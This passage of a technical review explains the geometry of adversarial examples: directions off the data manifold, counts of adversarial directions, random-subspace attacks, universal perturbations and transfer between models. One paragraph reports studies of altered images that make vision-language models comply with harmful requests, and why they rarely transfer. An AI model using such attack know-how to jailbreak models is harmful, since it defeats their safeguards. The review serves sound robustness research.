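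The appearance of the perturbations is some separate evidence. Perturbations along the manifold changed meaningful features: one that turned an 8 into a 2 pushed toward opening its loops, and one that turned a plane into a bird shortened its wings. Perturbations perpendicular to the manifold looked like noise around the object. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples until routes along the manifold are about as short as perpendicular ones, which would explain why perturbations for robust networks look more like the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes the related conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance.

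### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that training can leave a network sensitive to directions the data never use. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and computes

N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_m·ReLU(w_m·x).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. Their entries start as random numbers with variance 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values. All the training images lie in a linear subspace, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it.

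Gradient descent changes each wᵢ by adding multiples of training images. Every image lies in the subspace, so every change does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. This part has a squared length of about ℓ/d. It doesn't affect the output for any natural image, but it does once an attacker moves an image out of the subspace.

If k of the m units are active for an image, their leftover parts add up to a gradient perpendicular to the data, with a length of about √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues proved that this length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With 2,856 unused dimensions out of 3,072 and half of the units active, the typical length is 0.68. An image with pixel values of around 1 has a length of about 55, so a step much shorter than that along the gradient can change the output by several units. Outputs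 also don't grow very large during training, because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes once the network classifies an image correctly with high confidence.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, since the function could curve. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation by adding the leftover weights of the units that support the opposite class and subtracting those of the units that support the current one. They prove that this perturbation flips the sign of the network's output, and that the same direction, either added or subtracted, works for every image in the subspace. Their proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for the dimensions above. They regard this condition as a limitation of their proof method.

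Because the perpendicular gradient comes from the starting weights, there are two ways to reduce it. One is to start with smaller weights, since the gradient is proportional to their size. The other is L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Training on the data restores the useful part of the weights but not the part left over from their starting values. If each step removes 0.1%, less than 1% of the leftover part remains after 5,000 steps.

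In experiments with a three-layer network on MNIST digits confined to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data harder, but made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. The gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data does not affect accuracy on natural data, but it makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to attacks off the data manifold.

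Leftover weights are unlikely to be the main weakness of real image classifiers. They are random, so they contain no information about the classes and differ between networks that start from different weights. Perturbations that exploit them should rarely fool another network or help it learn the classes. Nakkiran's specially designed attacks fit that description, but ordinary attacks fooled a newly trained network about half the time. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with weight decay, which shrinks weights much as L2 regularisation does, and the networks were still easy to fool.

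Real photographs also vary a little in nearly every direction, so training does change the corresponding weights. The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the training data did not vary at all, because a boundary can fit noise only where the data vary at least slightly. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the data lie on a curved manifold.

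### Weak directions inside a network

Two papers from July 2026 look for similar weaknesses in hidden layers. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks the directions of each layer's activations by variance. Among the minor, low-variance directions, variance fell more slowly in networks trained in the usual way than in networks trained one layer at a time to control the distances within and between classes. The networks trained layer by layer also withstood attacks better on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues argue that a slow decline lets a small change in the image spread across many minor directions. However, the two training methods differ in many other ways, and the main comparison used the fast gradient sign method, which can overstate robustness.

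Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, studied models that describe images in words. Attacks tended to push the internal representations towards directions that the next layer's weights almost cancel, so the models lost information about the image. This mechanism differs from a boundary that runs close to the data, but it also exploits directions that matter little in normal use.

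### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If unconstrained directions were the whole explanation, a well-trained network would have no adversarial examples on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using images whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For a given letter and font, the manifold consists of all the images these transformations can produce.

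Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle, and the closest point on the manifold to an adversarial image was nearly always the original image. As with the autoencoders, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the manifold has only a handful of dimensions while the images have 784 pixels.

Stutz and colleagues then searched the manifold itself, by changing the numbers that generate an image instead of changing its pixels directly, and found adversarial examples there too, although with more difficulty. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, they used generative models to approximate the manifold. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and usually larger than those of ordinary attacks. Kindermans and Staats also found errors on the manifold in controlled tasks, as did Gilmer and colleagues,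 though the concentric-spheres task has only one dimension off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues regard adversarial examples on the manifold as ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar natural images. Training on such examples made their networks more accurate on new images. Larger training sets made networks more robust to attacks on the manifold but had little effect on robustness to attacks that were not restricted to it. This difference is good evidence for the argument from unconstrained directions, because additional natural images add examples on the manifold without constraining the network's output away from it.

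## How many directions around an input are adversarial

An attacker should be able to reach an error from the same image in many independent directions if adversarial examples fill broad regions, but in very few if they sit in small pockets. Researchers have counted the directions that work and have tested attacks restricted to a random selection of directions. Most of the results follow from the length of the perturbation and the distance from the image to the decision boundary.

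### Counting perpendicular directions

To count mutually perpendicular perturbations that fool a network, Tramèr and colleagues start from the linear approximation, in which a perturbation r raises the loss by g·r, where g is the gradient. If an error requires an increase of γ and r has an L2 length of at most ε, the share of its length that points along g must be at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

(The published paper has this ratio upside down.)

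Pythagoras's theorem then limits the number of perturbations. If we draw the gradient's direction as an arrow of length 1, the squares of its components along any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Each successful perturbation accounts for at least α² of that total, so there can be at most 1/α² of them. In the linear approximation, γ/‖g‖ is the distance from the image to the boundary, which gives

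number of directions = (ε / distance to the boundary)²,

rounded down and never more than the number of pixel values. An attacker can reach this limit by choosing perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient.

In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, the boundary is flat and 0.5 away, and the perturbation has a length of 5. The formula gives 100 adversarial directions. Each is about 84° from the direct route to the boundary, so a perturbation along it moves the image 0.5 towards the boundary and 4.97 parallel to it. With a length of 1.74, the longest that fits within the usual CIFAR-10 budget, there are 12 directions, and with a length of 0.5 there is one. The number of adversarial directions therefore depends on the length of the perturbation as well as on the network and the image.

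### Counts for handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with a budget of 5. They did not know in advance how large an increase in the loss would cause an error, so they tried several values and kept the set with the most perturbations that fooled the network. The counts include only these successful perturbations, not every one the formula predicts. They also tested each perturbation on a second network with a different architecture.

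| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the second network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the second network | 89% | 63% |

These are averages, and the most vulnerable digits had more than 200 adversarial directions in the fully connected network. A flat boundary would have to be 0.75 away to produce 44 directions. For a similar network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the gradient, at which a flat boundary would produce only 9. The two results may still be compatible, because halving the distance quadruples the number of directions, so a few very vulnerable digits can raise the average a lot.

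A budget of 5 is large for MNIST. It allows a typical pixel to change by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Goodfellow's lecture included a change of length 3.96 that turned an image into a true member of another class. By the formula, halving the budget would reduce the number of directions from 44 to about 11. Tramèr and colleagues also clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the perturbations they applied were not exactly perpendicular.

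The figures for random points depend on how one mixes the directions, so they may be weaker evidence than they appear that the adversarial region is solid between the counted directions. If a random mixture is as likely to subtract a direction as to add it, half of the mixtures point away from a flat boundary, and in the example with 100 directions only about 16% would cross it. If the mixtures only add directions, nearly all of them cross, because their components along the gradient add up. A typical such mixture moves the image a distance of about 4 towards the boundary, eight times as far as any single direction does. That would also explain why random points fooled the second network so much more often than single directions did. In that case, the 99% figure is evidence that the region continues between the counted directions, but not that it extends far beyond them.

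### Taking the closest direction first

Tramèr and colleagues also tried finding the best perturbation first and then looking for others perpendicular to it, but they found few. One search, which used a second-order approximation of the loss, found only one direction for a fully connected network, and it pointed almost exactly along the gradient. Another search, which stayed within the part of input space where the network is exactly linear, found 2.58 directions on average. One would expect both results near a flat boundary, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to it.

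In November 2026, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues reported a very different result for CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions, keeping every pixel value within its allowed range. The table gives the share of images for which the boundary lay within a certain L2 distance along some of these directions. Both networks are ResNet-50s.

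| Network and distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 8th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, within 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 14% |
| Standard, within 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Adversarially trained, within 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained, within 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 83% |

In the standard network, nearly as many images were within 0.25 of the boundary in the eighth direction as in the first. Even the perturbations in the fiftieth direction were hard to see.

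A single flat boundary can't explain this. For 54 of the 100 images, the nearest boundary was more than 0.1 away, so at most six perpendicular perturbations of length 0.25 could cross it if it were flat. But for 89 of the images, the boundary was still within 0.25 in the tenth direction. At least 43 images are in both groups, and each of these had ten such directions, more than a flat boundary allows.

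Having ten classes increases the number of adversarial directions, because an image has a boundary with each of the nine other classes. But if those boundaries were flat, a search that always found the shortest route would find only nine directions, and this one found fifty. The search is approximate and may leave part of a gradient to be found again as a later direction, so curvature does not explain all of the extra directions. It probably explains some of them, though. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found that the boundaries bent much more strongly within the subspaces they had found than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

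They also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and found that the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions. They conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout a large, continuous subspace, and that adversarial examples are not isolated. However, they recorded a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. This may have excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the standard network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary may be much farther away in those directions.

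### Attacks confined to a random subspace

A harder test for the attacker is to draw a subspace at random, without any knowledge of the network, and search only within it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi and colleagues extended their result on random noise to this case. If the subspace has m of the d dimensions, the shortest adversarial perturbation inside it is typically about

√(d/m)

times as long as the shortest one overall. The reason is that a random subspace contains, on average, a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length. Moving one unit along the best direction in the subspace therefore brings the image only √(m/d) closer to a flat boundary.

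An attacker who can search only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long. In the 3,072-pixel example, this raises the required length from 0.5 to 5, which is exactly the budget. An attacker who searches 31 random dimensions, about 1% of the total, therefore succeeds about half the time, and one who searches 46 succeeds about 95% of the time. A single random perturbation of length 5 succeeds about 1.5 times in 100 million.

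The proof covers curved boundaries only if they are very nearly flat. In this example, the radius of curvature would have to be more than 250 everywhere, while the longest diagonal of the pixel cube is only 55. The boundaries of real networks surely bend more sharply than that in places, but Fawzi and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for the networks they tested. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that this is because a random subspace mostly avoids the directions in which the boundary bends strongly.

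Godfrey and colleagues tested random subspaces with projected gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew a new subspace for each image, made up of either randomly chosen pixel values or random perpendicular directions, and plotted the attack's success rate against its budget. The curves for different numbers of dimensions had the same shape but different horizontal scales. They fell almost exactly on top of one another when the researchers multiplied the budget by

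- √(m/d) for the L2 norm, as Fawzi and colleagues had predicted
- m/d for the L-infinity norm.

A linear score follows both rules. In the L-infinity norm, an attack's effect is proportional to the number of pixel values it changes, so an attacker who controls a tenth of them gets about a tenth of the effect and needs ten times the budget to make up for it. In the L2 norm, the same attacker needs only 3.2 times the budget. The scaling works less well for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The best L1 attack on a linear score changes only the pixel value with the largest weight, and a random selection may not include it.

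Success rates fell sharply only when the attacker was limited to less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold depends on the perturbation budget, which is usually much larger than an attack on an ordinary network needs. In the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured, 98% of the images were within 0.25 of a boundary. If the boundary were flat, an attacker with a budget of 1.74 could reach it using about 63 random dimensions, or 2% of the total.

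### Small subspaces in practice

These results help explain why attackers can fool a network without access to its gradients. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives the example of SimBA, an attack that only submits images and observes the network's outputs. On ImageNet, it succeeds more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen pixel values out of about 150,000.

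Dohmatob and colleagues proved minimum success rates for attacks restricted to a subspace, for classifiers whose gradients change gradually. These minimums depend on how far the inputs are from the boundary and how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. In their simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution in d dimensions and a flat boundary runs through its centre. A random subspace with √d dimensions and a perturbation of length d^(1/4) are enough to move about 68% of the inputs on one side across the boundary. For d = 3,072, the subspace has 55 dimensions and the perturbation has a length of 7.4, while a typical input has a length of about 55.

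An attacker who knows something about the network can use a much smaller subspace, provided that the gradients at different images point in similar directions. If a few directions contain 90% of the gradients' squared length on average, one of the theorems implies that, for at least 87% of inputs, the gradient's projection onto the subspace spanned by those directions is at least half as long as the gradient itself. For these inputs, if the boundary is nearly flat, the shortest attack within the subspace is at most about twice as long as the shortest attack in any direction.

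*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a strong concentration of this kind in a 784-dimensional input space. Removing the perturbations' components along seven directions of strong response eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while doing the same for seven random directions made almost no difference.

This does not contradict the counts of 44 or 200 directions. In the example with 100 perpendicular perturbations, each succeeds only because it contains a small part of the gradient, so removing the gradient direction would make all 100 fail. There can therefore be many more perpendicular perturbations that work than directions that matter to the network.

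### Why random noise rarely finds an error

Random noise almost never crosses the flat boundary in the 3,072-pixel example. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* proves a general limit for noise spread evenly over a ball of radius δ around an image. If a flat boundary passes at a distance a from the image, the probability that the noise crosses it is at most

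½(1 − a²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of pixel values. With a = 0.5 and δ = 5, this is about 1 in 10 million for a CIFAR-10 picture and less than 10⁻³²⁸ for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues also describe a classifier that is accurate and robust to random noise but easy to attack. The points of two classes are spread evenly over two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between the centres. The balls overlap heavily, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so at least 98.9% of the points are on the correct side of the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the label of at least 98.9% of the points, and the gradient gives the best direction exactly. Random noise of up to the same length leads to a wrong label at most 4.2% of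 the time.

In another of their examples, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. The contrast then disappears, because random noise still has a fixed chance of causing an error.

They then tested trained networks. For each image on which an attack had succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to five or ten times as long as the adversarial one and checked whether any caused an error. The table compares their results for test images with what a flat boundary would produce at the distance the attack had found. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks each separated only two classes.

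| | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Up to 5 times as long, measured | 13.35% | 2.57% | not given |
| Up to 5 times as long, flat boundary | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Up to 10 times as long, measured | 57.43% | 40.57% | 2.5% |
| Up to 10 times as long, flat boundary | 99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

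Noise was much less effective than an attack, as the theorem predicts, but its success rates don't match those expected for a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise up to ten times as long as the attack fooled the network on 41% of the images, although it would have fooled it on almost none if the boundary were flat. On Fashion-MNIST, such noise fooled the network on 57% of the images, compared with nearly all of them for a flat boundary.

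The attack may have missed the shortest perturbation. If so, the boundary is closer than the calculation assumes, which could explain why noise succeeded more often than predicted, but not why it succeeded less often than predicted on Fashion-MNIST. For some Fashion-MNIST images, the adversarial region must be narrower than one side of a flat surface, at least at ten times the distance to the nearest error the attack found.

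### Which explanations fit the numbers

The pocket hypothesis fits the results for random subspaces badly. Suppose an error region is a ball whose centre is a distance r from the image. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions typically misses that centre by about 0.995r, so it usually reaches the ball only if the ball's radius is at least that large, which is too wide for a small pocket. Many tiny pockets might still intersect most random subspaces, but the hypothesis does not explain why the success rates follow the simple scaling that Godfrey and colleagues found.

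The argument from linearity predicts that scaling for both norms and gives the formula behind the count of perpendicular directions. Godfrey and colleagues regard their results as support for the argument. They also compared the results with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues on concentration of measure. Adapted to attacks within a subspace, that theorem suggests that the success rate depends on the budget but not on the number of dimensions, for both the L2 and L-infinity norms. The measurements do not obviously fit this, but Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the theorem gives only a limit and its proof relies on a series of approximations.

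All of these formulas use the distance to the boundary, such as 0.5, to calculate how many directions lead to an error, but they don't explain why training puts the boundary that close. It could be because the network relies on a faint pattern that really does predict the class, because features share directions inside the network, or because the boundary tilts along directions in which photographs hardly vary. If the boundary is nearly flat in each case, the number of directions that lead to an error is the same.

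The counts are also weak evidence about the shape of a class region far from the image. Salvatore and colleagues describe regions with more than 3,000 dimensions, and such a region could give an attacker one adversarial direction or a hundred, depending on the size of perturbation allowed.

To separate the remaining explanations, researchers have to examine which directions are adversarial. Jetley and colleagues did this by comparing the directions that attacks use with those that help to classify new images. Where the boundary bends may also help to separate the explanations. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary's curvature depended on how a network was trained much more than on its architecture.

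## Why one perturbation fools many inputs and many models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another network that the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer. It can happen between networks with different designs or networks trained on separate sets of images. Some single perturbations also fool a network on most images. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets scattered at random, an example that fooled one network would be no more likely than any other point to fool another. Broad adversarial regions make transfer far more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

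### Large regions can overlap without transfer

Suppose two networks each have a flat boundary 0.5 away from the same CIFAR-10 picture, and the shortest routes to the two boundaries form an angle θ. A perturbation of length ε straight towards the first boundary moves the picture ε cos θ towards the second, so it fools both networks if

ε cos θ > 0.5.

At length 1.74, the attack transfers if θ is less than about 73°. But if the two routes are unrelated, cos θ is typically about 1/√3072, and the attack moves the picture only 0.03 towards the second boundary. It fails to transfer even though each error region covers half of space and the two overlap in about a quarter of it. A perturbation just over 0.71 long, pointing equally towards both boundaries, would fool both networks, but an attacker who knows only the first network can't find it.

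Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial regions with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, but dimension alone can't explain their results. Two random flat subspaces of a 784-dimensional space generally meet only at a single point unless their dimensions add to more than 784. The fully connected networks had about 44 adversarial directions per digit, far too few for random subspaces to share a direction. Yet more than half of these directions also fooled the second network, so the two boundaries must have been similar.

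How an attack finds a perturbation also affects whether it transfers to another network. When Tramèr and colleagues searched only the part of input space where the first network is exactly linear, 17% of the perturbations they found transferred, compared with 95% for a single step along the gradient. For 70% of the digits, none of the perturbations from the restricted search fooled the second network.

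### Agreement on the wrong class

Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by making adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and testing them on a nearly linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function network.

| Share of digits given the maxout network's wrong label | Softmax classifier | Radial basis functions |
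|---|---|---|
| Among all the maxout network's errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Among digits that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

If two models each picked at random among the nine wrong labels, they would agree on 11% of the inputs that both misclassify. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. The weights of that classifier hardly depend on which sample of the data it learns from, so different networks end up with similar weaknesses. The researchers do not claim that this explains every shared mistake.

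The high agreement between the maxout network and the softmax classifier fits this hypothesis, but some of it may reflect which digits look alike. Almost any model that misclassifies a 4 is likely to label it a 9, and the experiment doesn't compare adversarial errors with ordinary ones. The radial basis function network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues interpret to mean that even this network behaves partly like a linear one.

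### How far apart two boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues directly measured how similar the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network are. They moved in a straight line from a test digit until the first model's label changed, and recorded how much earlier or later along the line a second model's label changed. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, and towards a random image that the first model put in another class.

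For most pairs of models and in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the first boundary. In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and the gap to a second neural network's boundary was 0.32. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63. A perturbation that fools the first model therefore has to be only a little longer to fool the second as well. The same pattern held for models that detect Android malware.

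The main exception was the support vector machine. Its boundary was much farther from the other models' boundaries in the directions of attacks on it, probably because it learned a separate classifier for each digit.

Accuracy alone limits how far apart two models' boundaries can be in ordinary directions, because both models must change their label somewhere between a 3 and the nearest 8. It doesn't impose such a limit in random directions, so the small gaps there are better evidence that the models learned similar boundaries.

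### A task on which attacks do not transfer

Some perturbations transfer because of the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues averaged images of handwritten 3s and 7s separately, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. They computed this shift without a model, and the digits remained easy to read, although some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier (which also uses products of pairs of pixels), and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

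Adversarial examples don't always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate and both are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by making a small change to the same digits. If adversarial examples always transferred between such models, nobody could protect a model against transferred attacks without also protecting it against direct ones.

One experiment altered two pixels in the centre of each image of a 3 or a 7, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel alone is informative about the class, so a linear classifier doesn't use them. But the sign of their product determines the class, and a quadratic classifier learns to use it.

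On the original digits, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two kinds of classifier. On the altered digits, both were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear classifier, but fooling the quadratic one required changing the signs of the centre pixels, and neither attack worked on the other model. Combining the two perturbations fooled both, so their adversarial regions overlapped, as in the example with two flat boundaries.

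Tramèr and colleagues built this dataset as a counterexample, which is enough to refute a universal rule. They leave open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way.

### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single perturbations that change a network's label for most photographs. They built each one from 10,000 ImageNet pictures by repeatedly adding the smallest change that would fool the network on the next picture, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 on its 256-level scale. Then they added each perturbation to 50,000 new pictures and counted how many labels changed in the original network and in five others.

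| Source network | Labels changed in that network | Labels changed in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

A perturbation built from only 500 pictures, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

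A universal perturbation of length 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 4% of the length of a typical ImageNet picture, is enough to fool a network, while random noise has to be roughly 20,000 long. The two lengths would be about the same if the boundaries near different pictures faced in unrelated directions. To compare those directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for many pictures. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they meet, so it gives the boundary's normal near that picture. Most of the normals lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the universal perturbation.

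The shared normals are only part of the explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that if every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary and the normals lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, then some perturbation in that subspace, with length of order √m, fools the classifier on most images. The attacker may have to add the perturbation to some images and subtract it from others. Random noise would need a length of order √d, where d is the number of pixel values. But in deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed length is too large to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

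The other part of their explanation is curvature. In certain directions, shared by most images, the boundary bends around the image, so a perturbation crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated these directions from 100 CIFAR-10 images. Random mixtures of them fooled a small convolutional network on nearly 85% of new images, while mixtures of the normals did considerably worse. Two networks with different designs shared some of the curved directions, which may be why universal perturbations transfer. More recently, Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries bend most strongly in the directions that attacks use.

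Universal perturbations push most pictures into a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that these classes occupy large regions of image space. However, a class can be easy to reach without occupying a large region. In the noise experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, the "truck" class was easy to reach but did not occupy a large region.

### Where transfer fails

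Transfer between image classifiers can be very weak. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a ResNet-50 using ordinary projected gradient descent and 500 pictures that all the networks in the comparison had classified correctly. With a budget of 4/255, the attack fooled the ResNet-50 every time. The same altered pictures fooled a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, 3.4% of the time, and two vision transformers 1.4% and 3.6% of the time. Raising the budget to 16/255 increased the average for these three networks only from 2.8% to 6.2%. At this larger budget, an attack aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded on 99.4% of pictures for the ResNet-50 and on none for the other three.

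These rates are far below those for universal perturbations. The comparison is rough because the networks are different, but the kind of attack probably matters too. An attack on one picture can exploit any quirk of the network near that picture, while a perturbation that has to work on 10,000 pictures must exploit something the pictures have in common, and other networks are more likely to be sensitive to that as well.

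A shared architecture isn't enough for attacks to transfer either. Attacks designed for the standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry on handwritten digits, with error rates of 19.6% on the adversarially trained model and 40.9% on the standard one.

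Adversarially trained networks have more in common with one another than standard networks do. Attacks transferred between four of them, all with different architectures, 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Transferred attacks were thus about 18% as successful as direct ones, compared with about 3% for attacks from the standard ResNet-50 on other standard networks. Some of this transfer may come from pictures that are so close to the decision boundary in every adversarially trained network that almost any perturbation fools them all.

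Wang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on successful attacks. They mapped whether raising each pixel value would clearly increase the loss, clearly reduce it or make little difference. Maps from different standard networks had almost nothing in common, while those from different robust networks were consistently similar. The same contrast appeared in models that answer questions about pictures. Attacks on one robust image encoder fooled models with another robust encoder 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. Attacks on the standard CLIP encoder almost never transferred to the robust ones.

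In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute some failures of transfer to how models represent their inputs. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second rotates its internal representation and compensates for the rotation when reading it out. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change added directly to the representation doesn't, because the same list of numbers represents a different direction in the second network. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network is on average √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, or about 3.5% with 512 dimensions. The effect is as likely to help as to harm.

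They tested this with ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were made for, while perturbations of a hidden layer worked much worse on new networks. Hidden-layer perturbations transferred somewhat better at the first layer tested, where the networks' representations had probably diverged least. However, the limits on the image perturbations were well above the usual 8/255, so visible patterns may explain part of their success.

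This distinction may help explain why images altered to make one vision-language model comply with harmful requests almost never work on others, as Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues independently found in 2024. Many of these models have an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues compared how different models represented 100 pictures. No two models had similar representations just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the pictures in much the same way. Perturbations of the projector's output did transfer, so the projectors seem to prevent altered images from transferring.

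Gupta and colleagues prove that a perturbed image would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. The failures to transfer therefore show that the models respond differently to altered images, even if they describe ordinary ones similarly. Although an image is an input, Gupta and colleagues conclude that it acts on these models more like a change to a representation than like a change to the input.

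### What each explanation predicts about transfer

High-dimensional geometry alone gives little reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between models. Concentration-of-measure theorems show that most inputs lie near an error of any imperfect classifier, but two classifiers can have their errors in different places. If each misclassifies 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, a point that fools one has only a 1% chance of fooling the other.

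If all networks resemble one linear classifier, attacks should transfer between almost any two networks trained on the same task, and the networks should agree on the wrong label. Results for handwritten digits fit this prediction fairly well, but those of Wang and colleagues fit it badly. Their targeted attacks with ordinary projected gradient descent never produced the intended label in another architecture, and even the best of six attacks designed to transfer produced it only 11.7% of the time on average. However, agreement is harder to achieve with ImageNet's thousand classes than with the ten digits.

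According to the predictive-features argument, attacks transfer between networks that have learned similar features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled pictures they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, where every bird is labelled "cat". The better an architecture trained on these pictures classified ordinary photographs, the more often attacks made against the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture's similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both its accuracy and its vulnerability to the attacks. The digits with altered centre pixels also fit the argument, because the two classifiers learned different features and attacks stopped transferring between them.

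If superposition causes adversarial examples, two networks can use the same features and still have different weaknesses, because an attack depends on how the features overlap. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, attack transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. These networks all relied on the same inputs to predict each class, so shared predictive features can't explain the difference in transfer. To separate the two explanations in image classifiers, researchers would need to measure transfer between networks that use the same features but arrange them differently, which nobody has done yet.

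## What large adversarial regions mean for defences

If adversarial regions were few and small, a defender could find and correct them one by one. Because they are broad, the defender can instead try to move the whole decision boundary away from the data, detect adversarial inputs before the network classifies them, or replace the network's single answer with a vote among its answers for many noisy copies of the input.

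### Correcting errors one at a time

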